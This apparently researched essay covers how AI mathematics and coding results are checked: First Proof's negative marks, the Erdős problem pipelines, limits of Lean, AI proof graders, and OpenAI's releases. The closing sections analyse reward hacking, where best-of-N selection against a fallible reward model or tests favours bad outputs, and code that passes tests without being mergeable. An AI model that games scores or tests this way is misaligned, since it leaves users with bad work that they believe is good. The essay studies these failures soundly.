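In the third batch, First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks to encourage systems to submit nothing rather than a wrong answer. Each of five systems again had 24 hours and no human input, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) specifies one attempt per question. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the correctness score ran from −1 to 1, an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above, and a blank scored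 zero.

Suppose, to simplify, that every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong one −1. If a system's answer has a chance p of being correct, submitting it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. That is positive when p is above one half, so the system should submit answers that are more likely right than wrong and leave the others blank. With a penalty of c for a wrong answer instead of 1, the average is p − c(1 − p), and submitting is worthwhile only if

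p > c / (1 + c).

With no penalty, as in June, a system loses nothing by submitting everything. A penalty of 1 suits a reader for whom a wrong proof is as harmful as a correct one is useful. To get only answers that are at least 90 percent likely to be correct, a reader would have to set the penalty at 9, and for 99 percent, at 99. The intermediate marks that referees could give also change how sure a system needs to be before it submits. If a correct but untidy proof scores only 0.5 and a wrong one still scores −1, the system needs to be two-thirds sure.

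Abstaining helps only if the system can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of solving each of five problems and a 10 percent chance of solving each of five others. If it submits every answer, its expected total is zero. If it can identify the hard problems and leaves them blank, its expected total is 4. If it has only its overall success rate of 50 percent to go on, its expected total is zero however many answers it leaves out.

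Only one of the five systems left any blanks. This was Siege, which Anthropic had built on Claude Opus 5.5. The last column applies the simplified marks to each system's results, so it is not First Proof's own total:

| System | Correct | Not correct | Blank | Total at +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
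| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

MerLean gave more correct answers than Siege but scores lower once wrong answers count against the total. A mathematician who had to check every submission would probably prefer Siege, since three of its five answers were correct, compared with four of MerLean's ten. Although Siege left five problems blank, its answers were still correct less often than those of GPT-6 Astra, which answered every problem and got 70 percent right. The results don't show whether leaving those five blank was wise, because that depends on how often Siege would have answered them correctly.

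First Proof's headline reported "up to 9/10 problems", a count of correct answers to which blanks and wrong answers both add nothing. Developers who care more about the headline than about the total score therefore still have an incentive to submit everything. The penalty for wrong answers can change their behaviour only if readers of the results pay attention to it.

### Comparing one batch with the next

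In October, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the pooled figure rose from seven to ten. If the blanks and ProofCouncil's missing answer in June count as failures, the systems' average score rose only slightly, from 42.5 percent in June to 46 percent in October. Neither the pooled figure nor the average is a good measure of progress, because both depend on which systems entered. Adding a weak system nearly always lowers the average but can never lower the pooled figure. The October average, for example, includes a zero from Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run.

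Comparing the two entrants that took part in both rounds is more informative. OpenAI's model went from five correct answers to seven, while its cost fell from $117 to $36. First Proof says that ProofCouncil also solved two more problems than before, but by the verdicts it solved three more, going from six to nine. First Proof seems to have counted a problem that ProofCouncil never answered in June as solved. ProofCouncil, which used GPT-6 Astra among its models, got two more correct answers than Astra alone but cost $1,888, about 52 times as much. Both systems probably improved, although the problems were different and the human proofs could now run to 12 pages.

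Jiang and colleagues also tried the October problems on their own harness, Ansatz, which also solved nine out of ten by their count, though under looser conditions than ProofCouncil faced. They disclose that Ansatz had solved eight when its time ran out, and that it solved one of the remaining two after they lifted the limit for both. They also disclose that a second language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, which they say is not a review of the proofs. They have some evidence of how much the choice of checker matters. On the June problems, they tested a version of the harness that reviewed its own claims, and a fresh AI verifier then rechecked 206 of the claims it had accepted and rejected 20. The researchers did not choose the 206 at random, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 10 percent.

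*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by many of the same researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, argues that a success rate can hide such differences. It recommends that evaluators report the resources a system used, the help people gave it and who reviewed the results. For example, on the 2024 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, two Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together earned 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal, after experts had translated the problems into formal languages. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model had earned 35 points, a gold-medal score. The seven-point difference would be a fair measure of progress only if the systems had worked under the same conditions. Students in the contest get no such translation, and they hand in one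 set of answers without an expert first choosing the best of several.

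## Checking AI answers to hundreds of open problems

First Proof's organisers recruited 30 referees for 39 proofs in June. Few people could arrange that for several hundred problems, so anyone who tries AI on a long list needs a way to discard most of the answers before an expert reads them. Google DeepMind tried this in December 2025 with questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and published how many answers survived each stage of checking.

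The questions came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,100 of Erdős's problems. A problem marked "open" there may already have a published solution. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the label roughly means that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

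### From 700 problems to 13 answers

The researchers gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia's own verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 answers. Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then narrowed these to 27 candidates. Their job was to shrink the pool quickly, even if some of their judgments were unreliable. A smaller group of specialists read the remaining answers carefully. When they were satisfied that an answer was correct but couldn't tell whether it was new, they asked experts outside the team.

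| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressed the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 5 |

The 12 answers without a clear grade included some to open-ended questions. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed. The verifier's accuracy on the graded answers it accepted was therefore 31.5 percent, or 6.5 percent if a good answer must also address the intended question.

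The verifier was still useful, since it spared people from reading 488 answers. But it accepted at least 22 percent of the wrong ones (137 out of at most 625). The team could not have graded every answer, so nobody knows how many correct ones the verifier rejected.

Each of the 50 correct answers that missed the intended question contained a valid proof of something Erdős had not meant to ask, often something trivial. In some cases, Bloom's website or Erdős's own writing had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings. The website explains which conventions it follows, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation, so it often used the other meaning. A reader who checked only the logic would have accepted 63 answers, of which only 13 addressed the intended question.

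Many of the 50 must have been easy to spot, though the rest took much more work. The specialists received only 27 candidates, so the first readers had presumably already set aside at least 36 technically correct answers.

### Is it valid, is it the right question, and is it new?

To check that an argument is valid, a mathematician needs the proof and a good knowledge of the field, and the length of the proof limits the work. Checking that the argument answers the intended question requires finding out what the person who posed the question meant, which can involve reading decades-old papers. Checking that a result is new requires searching a whole literature, where the same result may appear in different terms or as a passing remark.

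Feng and colleagues report that the last two checks together took longer than any other step, and that the literature search was the hardest part for the experts. They at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they investigated. The count of 13 had also once been substantially higher. Some of these losses came only after they had circulated the solutions privately to outside experts, and were due to earlier literature rather than mistakes in the proofs.

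In five of the 13 cases, Aletheia had found a published solution. In three more it produced its own proof, and people later found an earlier one. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

That leaves two problems that Aletheia was apparently the first to solve and three that it solved in part. The researchers' experts thought that none of the five results deserved a research paper by itself, though a collaboration later wrote a paper generalising one of them. Five is an upper limit, because a search can miss earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues think it quite likely that people had already found all five results and not considered them worth publishing.

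They also worry about what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without credit. They read Aletheia's logs to make sure it had not copied the three rediscovered proofs directly, but they couldn't rule out that it had learned them in training.

### What Lean settles

Writing the proofs in Lean would have settled whether they were valid, but Feng and colleagues saw two drawbacks. Very little of the research literature exists in Lean, so a system that works in it has fewer known results to build on. Many of the problem statements are also flawed if read literally, so an expert still has to decide whether a formal proof addresses what Erdős meant.

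The paper's main example is Problem 75, which concerns infinite graphs, or infinite networks of points joined by lines. Erdős asked whether a graph can need ℵ₁ colours (the smallest uncountable number) to keep joined points from sharing a colour, even though each large finite part of it contains a big set of points with no lines between them. Aletheia gave a correct proof that such a graph exists, using a theorem from 2020. A second Google model proved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about.

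Outside experts then pointed out that this was not the intended problem. The website had accurately copied Erdős's own misstatement from a 1995 paper. In its correct form, the stronger version also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, and the model's graph has more. The model's argument for the stronger version also had an invalid step, though the researchers could repair it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. Essentially the same argument had already appeared in a 1982 paper by Erdős and two colleagues. Lean would have rejected the invalid step. But it would have accepted the repaired proof of the wrong question, and it does not compare proofs with earlier papers.

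A formal statement can also contain errors that the original did not. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A system could then give a valid proof that the formal statement is false and appear to have disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

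Anyone competent in Lean would notice that mistake, but other statements are much harder to read. A recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of new code. In a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that matter, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The author considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a garbled version of a true theorem will often be false and so impossible to prove. The argument wouldn't work for an open problem, because nobody knows in advance whether the intended statement is true.

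In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) sought to match the formal statements to the intended problems before any system started work. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Fifty of the formal statements came from a public library, and where it had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the most faithful one. An automated process wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them all. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the approved statement using only Lean's standard axioms. Users still have to trust Comparator, the sandbox it runs in and Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step.

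In the Google study, people had to check whether each answer addressed the right question. Here Bloom decided once for each problem what the right question was, and the benchmark can then test any number of systems without another expert reading a proof. The answers are also more likely to be new. Many mathematicians have worked on most of these problems, so a forgotten solution is less likely than for the obscure ones that Aletheia solved.

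Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other models resolved none. The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more, including the oldest on the list, which Erdős posed in 1931. The other 63 conjectures remain open. The total cost was more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run.

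People still have to make some judgments after Comparator accepts a proof. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts. Bloom's first impression is that these contain three distinct arguments, but he and Adamczewski say that a proper opinion will take time. The formal result for that problem shows only that a function with a certain property exists, while the argument seems to give a specific one. Bloom and Adamczewski describe the proofs as certainly correct but not yet "digested", and they leave full accounts to human experts.

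Their paper also describes an earlier search by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. These nine statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. The answer to another depends on the definition of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under a second, and it remains open under a third.

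Requiring proofs in Lean can also make a system look weaker than it is. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before formalising it, especially if it first has to prove standard results that nobody has yet written in Lean.

### AI graders for ordinary proofs

Most research mathematics still has no Lean version, so it would be useful for an AI to check proofs written in prose. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make this easier in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. A language model first rewrites the proof as a series of short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the earlier results it relies on are correct. A final step decides which objections are serious. The aim is to keep a bad step from going unnoticed in a long proof.

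They tested the method on proofs from First Proof's June round, for which referees' reports show the real errors. They left out one system whose proofs each had many errors, and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones, with 24 errors in all. When GPT-5.5 read each proof and listed its errors, it found 54 percent of the errors the referees had found. With the rewriting step it found 66 percent, and repeated runs raised this to 71 percent. About a quarter of its objections in a single run matched nothing in the referees' reports.

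A grader that misses a third of errors may accept fewer than a third of flawed proofs, because it needs to catch only one error to reject a proof. It is most likely to accept flawed proofs that have a single error. The test probably overstates the grader's accuracy, since it excludes the proofs on which referees disagreed. It also includes only three correct proofs, too few to show how often the grader would reject correct work.

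The results were worse on published research. The researchers ran a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 100 papers whose authors had later announced a correction. The papers contained 109 known errors, and the model missed roughly 40 percent of them even after eight runs. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never reported.

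In the June test the method also checked whether a proof addressed the problem as set. That check might catch a proof of something else, but it can't help with a question like problem 75, where the wording was wrong before the system received it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of open problems avoids prose proofs because Epoch AI considers them laborious and error-prone for people to grade and doesn't trust AI graders on advanced material.

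### Ten results in August and 372 in October

OpenAI made two large releases of mathematics in 2026, and they gave the public quite different evidence. The August release came from an internal version of Astra, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls it "a selection of ten results". The results included new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and a disproof of a long-standing conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. People turned the arguments into papers with the model's help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean.

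All ten results are proved, but OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows AI releases, noticed the omission at once. OpenAI did give a cost, of roughly $2,000 in tokens for finding the solutions. (Willison took this as the price of each solution, but OpenAI's wording suggests that it covers all ten.)

Counting only successful attempts can greatly understate the cost of a solution. In the FrontierMath Erdős run, the two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per success.

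In October OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had tried. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and obtained 372 groups of results, which it published as 722 manuscripts. That is a success rate of about 9 percent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27 percent. Counting only full solutions, the success rate is about 6 percent. Leech and colleagues also point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 percent, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on which problems are chosen.

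| Test or release | Problems tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 | 5 apparently new | 0.7% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | not published | 10 | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results | 9% |

These rates don't rank the systems, because the problems differ in difficulty and the successes passed different checks.

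The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained the next day that "We know nothing about the failure rate" (Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*). The figure of 4,000 resolves much, but not all, of that complaint. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, 9 percent is close to the model's pass@1 on this list. But Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布722篇AI数学手稿，成果与验证引发数学界质疑* (2026) reports that the MIT mathematician Sutherland wants people to treat the single-agent claim as unconfirmed until others can reproduce it.

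OpenAI also says that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each failed problem used as much as each solved one, the average is about 32 hours per success when the failures are included.

### How much of the October release is proved

Unlike the August results, many of the October ones had no Lean proof. On the day of the release, by Huxiu's count, 162 of the 722 manuscripts had a Lean proof of their main result. Two days later the share had risen to about 42 percent, or 300 of 719, a figure that Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) attributes to OpenAI. In November, Xena put the share of papers with at least some Lean code at around 45 percent, but noted that for about 38 of 290 theorems the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Without those, the share would be roughly 35 percent.

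One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary of the conjecture. The corollary is already an impressive result, but a human reader or more Lean code is still needed to check the proof of the full conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the full proof and described it only as accompanying the paper, but someone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume that it does.

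GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted six papers in December about spaces that have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean has not checked the claim that there are infinitely many.

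Mistakes in the October manuscripts were found quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one withdrawn paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

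The three withdrawals among about 420 manuscripts without a Lean proof are weak evidence that the rest are correct, because a paper can only be withdrawn once somebody has found a mistake, and after one day hardly anyone had read them. The manuscripts also depend on one another. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether some procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a mathematician who wants to use it may have to check three papers.

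### Who does the checking

At First Proof's ratio of referees to proofs, checking the roughly 420 manuscripts without a Lean proof would take more than 300 expert referees. The actual number needed is probably higher, because First Proof's problems all had known proofs of at most eight pages, while one of the October papers (which does have a Lean proof) is 199 pages long.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He told her the paper was unintelligible and that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". That policy makes sense for human authors, whose badly written proofs of famous problems are usually wrong. But a badly written AI proof may be correct, so an editor who rejects it unread risks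 losing a real result.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution". In 1979 they had argued, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that a formal check can't replace this process. They now add that human attention is limited, and that a flood of manuscripts will use it up before anyone can separate the good from the bad. This worry is serious for the manuscripts without Lean proofs. It is less convincing for the others, because nobody has to verify that those theorems are true as stated in Lean. People still have to check the statements, understand the ideas and look for earlier work, but they can start with the results they care about most.

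The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is much more enthusiastic about the results, but he thinks much of their value depends on people understanding them. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he writes that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. He accepts that people could hand this work to AI too, but he would rather keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

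More formalisation would relieve people of checking validity, but careless formalisation can create new work. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They expect that a hasty effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long, and his own computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the proof compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

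## More samples against a fallible test or score

Lean catches invalid steps in a proof, but most AI work has no checker that reliable. Programmers usually test code on a few inputs, and companies often score text with a reward model. Both checks sometimes favour bad outputs. A user can try to compensate by running the model until an output passes the test, or by generating N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Either method often helps at first, but the gains from retrying against a test level off, and choosing the highest score from too many outputs can make the result worse.

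### Trying until the tests pass

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling in 2024 on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks that each come with a few tests. They collected at least 200 solutions per task from each of a range of models, the strongest being GPT-4o. They used HumanEval's own tests as the verifier, then checked which solutions really worked using HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same tasks. A false positive was a solution that passed HumanEval's tests but failed those in HumanEval+. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and one model's solution also cut off everything after the decimal point. HumanEval's tests missed the mistake because they used only whole numbers.

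The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. The researchers suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a test that lets through a fixed share of bad solutions will let through more when a model produces more of them.

More attempts make it more likely that some solution passes, but not that the passing solution is good. Each attempt ends with an accepted good solution, an accepted bad one, or a rejection, and after a rejection the user tries again with the same odds. The solution that finally passes is therefore as likely to be good as one accepted on the first attempt. If a stronger model's single attempts are right more often than this, the weaker model cannot match it with any number of attempts. In the experiment, many of the weaker models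 could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

Stroebl and colleagues also give a simplified model of the process, with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In it, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and the model solves these on 87 percent of attempts. The other 42 percent are hard, and it solves them on 13 percent. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. With those numbers, 1,000 tasks would go as follows if the user stops working on each task as soon as a solution passes:

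| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 38% |
| No limit (total) | 0 | 716 | 284 | 72% |

Even with unlimited attempts, the user ends up with 716 correct solutions, fewer than a model that solved 75 percent of the tasks on its first attempt would produce. Improving the tests helps much more than further sampling. If the tests accepted 5 percent of wrong solutions instead of 25 percent, the same small model would eventually solve about 890 tasks.

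### When another attempt does more harm than good

The 284 wrong solutions in the last row also do damage, since the user believes they work. Suppose a correct solution is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c, and giving up is worth 0. As with First Proof's negative marks, accepting a solution is then better than giving up only if its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). The threshold is 50 percent when c is 1, 67 percent when c is 2, and 91 percent when c is 10.

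Comparing these thresholds with the last column of the table shows when to stop. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, because a solution that first passes on the third is more likely wrong than right. If the harm is twice the benefit, the user should stop after one. If it is ten times the benefit, the user should not use the model with these tests at all, because even a solution that passes on the first attempt is less than 91 percent likely to be right.

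The calculation assumes sampling is free, so none of this depends on its price. Later acceptances are less reliable because more of the remaining tasks are hard. Hard tasks make up 42 percent of the original set, 83 percent of those still open after one attempt, and 97 percent after two. If all tasks were equally difficult, an acceptance on any attempt would be as reliable as one on the first, and a user with free samples should either take none or keep sampling until one is accepted.

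The real HumanEval data gave similar results. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a success, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. At lower penalties, the best number varied a lot. The false positive rate rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, which made more attempts worthwhile for them. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

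Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI says that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. If a verifier never accepts bad work, these wrong rejections only mean that more attempts are needed. But if it accepts some bad work, they also lower the eventual accuracy, because each one gives a bad solution another chance to pass. On the hard tasks above, tests that rejected half of the correct solutions would cut the eventual accuracy from 37 to 23 percent.

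### Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

HumanEval+ is only a longer list of tests, and code in a software project usually has to do more than produce correct results. Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge the changes that contributors propose (called pull requests), and they may reject working code if it ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to change later.

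METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, and all but 31 had passed its tests. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or an AI had written each change. The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68 percent of these, so METR treated a 68 percent acceptance rate as a full score.

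After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would still not have been merged. The reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. Scores were also about half as high when METR counted any change that the reviewers considered more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, so small remaining fixes don't fully explain the gap.

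METR doesn't take this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one try and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. However, METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI changes.

If half of the changes that pass the tests are bad, a maintainer who merges them unread benefits overall only if the harm from a bad merge is smaller than the benefit of a good one. I expect few maintainers would consider the harm that small, and running the model again against the same tests would not change the proportion of passing changes that are bad.

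Evidence on newer models comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers listed what they would require before merging a change. A solution that breaks any essential requirement scores zero. In one task, the model has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function to print the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaves correctly, so it would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

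Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5 percent, while GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent and Kimi K3 scored 17.7 percent. These scores are not merge rates, because a solution that meets every essential requirement can still lose marks for lesser faults. Opus 5.5 must therefore have met the essential requirements at least 45.5 percent of the time. The scores also don't give false positive rates, because some of the failing solutions did not work. A language model grades some of the requirements, which adds another fallible verifier.

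Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine gave no significant speed-up or made the software slower on its main workload. Most of the tests merged with the changes also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown whether a change made the software faster.

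### Why the winning score is too high

A user who runs a pass-or-fail test and stops at the first pass never throws away a good solution for a worse one. That can happen with best-of-N, because a new output replaces the current choice whenever it scores higher, even if it is worse.

The winner's curse appears even in the simplest case. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Let an output's score S be its true quality Q plus an error E, where Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. S then has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.

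Q and E have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given score. The winner is therefore worth about 1.8, half of what its score suggests. A picker who could see true quality would have found an output worth 2.5. In general, the expected quality of an output with score S is

S × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)).

If the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, the best of 100 scores about 5.6 but is worth only 1.1.

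Selection can still improve results despite the curse. In the first example, the top-scoring output of 1,000 is worth about 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the top-scoring output of 100. But the winning score tends to overstate the winner's quality, and the gap widens as N grows. A second judge with independent errors can score the winner to give an estimate without this selection bias. Running the same reward model again won't help if it repeats the same error.

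### When extreme scores are mostly error

Normal errors do less harm because very large ones are so rare. In the example above, an output with a score of 10 might have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or a quality of 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has far more extreme values (a "heavy tail"). If the errors follow this distribution, the output with a quality of 0 is about 69,000 times as likely as the even split. A very high score then mostly indicates a very large error and is almost no evidence of quality.

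When errors have heavy tails and quality does not, the quality of the best-of-N winner eventually falls back to that of a random output as N grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. They showed that a model trained to maximise such a score can also score very highly while being no more useful than before. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, so this is more a risk for future scores than a problem with those in use.

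*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to cases where quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner's quality approaches that limit as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off below the limit. With heavy tails, it returns to the average. In simulations of selection from up to 512 outputs, quality rose and then fell for the four heaviest-tailed error distributions tested, no matter how closely the score tracked quality overall. A closer match only delayed and reduced the fall. With a much milder tail, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

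Even normal errors can do harm if the score is less accurate for bad outputs than for good ones, because the highest scores then go to bad outputs with large errors in their favor. In some simulations of this kind, the top-scoring output was worse than one picked at random. In one simulation where quality declined, the score still ranked outputs with 83 percent accuracy, which would look respectable on most tests of reward models.

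### How quality changes as N grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already reported the rise and fall in experiments with language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments on so many outputs would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, used a proxy to pick the best of N outputs, and scored that output with the gold model. As N increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then declined.

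To compare best-of-N with other methods, they measured how far selection moves a model's outputs from what it would normally produce. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For best-of-N it is

log N − (N − 1)/N.

We can derive this by ranking outputs by score and letting u be an output's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary output is equally likely to have any u. For the best of N outputs, u has probability density N·u^(N−1), since the other N − 1 must all rank lower. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over selected outputs, which is log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula.

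The divergence is about 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. It depends only on N, so it measures how hard someone has selected but not how good the score is. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score was close to d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. When d is small, the first term dominates and selection helps. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then shrinks.

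Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a theorem about the shape of this curve. As N increases, the winner's expected quality must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", although no hacking occurs when quality rises throughout.

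The theorem is also too strong, because it is stated for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose half of the outputs in the bottom 90 percent by score are good, and all of those in the top 10 percent are good except the ones ranked between the top 1 in 1,000 and the top 1 in 100,000, which are all bad. The chance that the highest-scoring output is good then changes direction twice as the number of samples grows, rising from 55 percent with one sample to about 95 percent with 30, falling to about 6 percent with 5,000, and rising again to almost 100 percent with a million.

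Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which the curve can't change direction more often than quality does as the score rises. If quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, the curve has at most one peak, and Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion holds. That is probably the usual case, but anyone relying on it should check.

### Taking fewer samples

If quality peaks at some N, finding that peak and stopping there requires knowing the true quality of some outputs. Gui and colleagues propose a check on "tail calibration" that compares the average quality of the highest-scoring outputs with the average for all outputs. If the top group is worse, increasing N will eventually lower quality.

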